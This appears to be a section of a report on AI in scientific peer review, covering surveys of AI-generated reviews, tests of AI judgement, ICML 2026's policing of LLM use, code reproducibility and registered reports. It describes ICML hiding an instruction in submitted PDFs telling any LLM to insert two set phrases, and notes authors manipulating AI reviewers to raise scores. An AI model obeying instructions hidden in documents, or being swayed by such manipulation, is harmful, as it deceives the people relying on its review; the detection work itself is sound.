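In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews were rated worse than the human ones for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful advice.

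| Committee members' view of the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found problems a person would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It missed points a person would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed their evaluation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

The survey measures opinions, and the people who answered knew which reviews came from AI. Human reviews also came with scores, so authors had more reason to resent them. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also considered the AI reviews more thorough. Nobody tested whether the AI reviews helped the conference choose better papers. Few committee members changed their minds, so the effect on decisions was probably small.

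Many reviewers use LLMs outside any official trial. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers for its 2026 meeting choose between a rule that banned LLMs and one that allowed limited help. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains how the organisers checked reviewers under the ban. They hid an instruction in each submitted PDF for any LLM to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

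The trick exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM. ICML rejected 497 papers because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the rule. The organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001, far lower than an ordinary detector can achieve, and a person checked every case. However, the method catches only people who give the PDF to an LLM and paste in its answer. The rejections also penalised co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

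Reviewers' unofficial use of AI may already affect which papers are accepted. Wang and colleagues cite a study of ICLR 2024 in which at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. Papers that received an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers, and 4.9 points higher in borderline cases.

### How well AI judges research

AI reviewers are better at producing criticisms than at judging how much they matter. In a study of 82 papers from Nature journals, 45 scientists assessed criticisms from people and from GPT-5.2. On a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, the model scored 60.0% and the best human review 48.2%. But the model's individual criticisms were less often correct, so someone would have to check each one before using it to reject a paper.

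Dycke and Gurevych ran a more demanding test, which Wang and colleagues also describe. They took 133 accepted AI papers and made 391 edits that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its conclusions, plus 540 that left the science intact. The AI reviewers' scores didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. A screening system with this weakness would let through the papers that editors most need to catch. The system's design makes a difference, though. Biswas and colleagues had better results with errors they inserted themselves, where their multi-stage system clearly beat a simple LLM reviewer.

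Screening also requires comparing papers. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and compared their answers with experts' choices across 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

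With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so even the 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the small differences between models mean little. Proposals are also harder to judge than finished papers, which contain results that a reviewer can check. But nothing in the rerun suggests that models automatically get better at this kind of judgement as they become more capable at other tasks.

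Using several AI reviewers may not help as much as using several people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and finds that fully AI-generated reviews resemble one another more than the others do. The difference is modest (average similarity of 0.486 versus 0.467), and part of it is probably shared style, because the comparison covers reviews of different papers. But if the models also share blind spots, a conference that relied on them would make the same mistake with every paper of a certain kind. Authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers, and experiments show that some attempts raise scores without improving the research.

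For now, an AI review is a cheap way to find possible errors for a person to check. None of these trials provides the evidence needed to justify using one to rank papers, or to reject them without a human reader.

### Data, code and methods

Avasthi wants preprint servers to judge papers by the records that research produces, such as raw data, code, laboratory protocols and earlier versions of files. Servers would quickly pass papers that include these records and hold the rest for a closer look. Honest authors already have most of this material, so attaching it should take them little effort.

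Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which access to code, logs and records of each run raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. The auditors found errors that were hard to see in the paper alone.

Avasthi also expects convincing records to be hard to fake at scale, but this is less certain. The automated system that wrote 166 papers kept its code, logs and results for all of them, yet most of the papers were weak. A paper can also use real data and still not be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 3,465 studies that looked for links between selected exposures and health outcomes in NHANES, a large US health survey. The review found that 411 of them were effectively redundant. Anyone can download the data, so these papers could easily have passed a data check. Such checks are better at exposing invented or mistaken results than at finding trivial ones.

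Screening also requires someone to run the code. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Trisovic and colleagues tried to rerun more than 9,000 R files that researchers had shared in an online repository, and 74% failed on the first attempt. Many failures had simple causes, such as a missing software package, so a server that rejected every paper whose code didn't run would turn away a lot of honest work. AI agents could fix some of these problems, and a server could begin by checking only that the files exist and match the paper's description.

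AI can't yet safely replace people in checking whether results can be reproduced. In a randomised study of 103 teams, teams without AI reproduced the results in 94% of cases, teams assisted by AI in 91%, and teams led by AI in about 37%. The teams without AI also found more coding errors. Newer agents may do considerably better, but a journal would have to test them on its own papers before relying on them.

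Repeating an experiment with new data is a stronger test but much more expensive, so no server could require it of 40,000 papers a month. It makes more sense for the few results that other researchers, doctors or governments intend to use. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. However, authors must first translate the proof into that language, and the computer can't judge whether the theorem is interesting.

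Journals can also assess a study before its results are known. For a registered report, reviewers examine the question and the planned method, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. In *An excess of positive results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but in only 44% of registered reports. The gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary journals miss many negative results, although some authors may choose registered reports for riskier ideas. In another 2021 study, Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate published papers, and registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria.

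An LLM can write a persuasive study plan too, so reviewers still need to know the field. Registered reports also require reviewers to read the work twice, before and after the data come in, so they are a poor answer to a shortage of reviewers. They suit experiments and clinical trials much better than theory or exploratory work. Preprint servers can't offer them, because authors post after the research is done, but the servers could ask authors to link to a plan they registered beforehand and show readers which papers have one.
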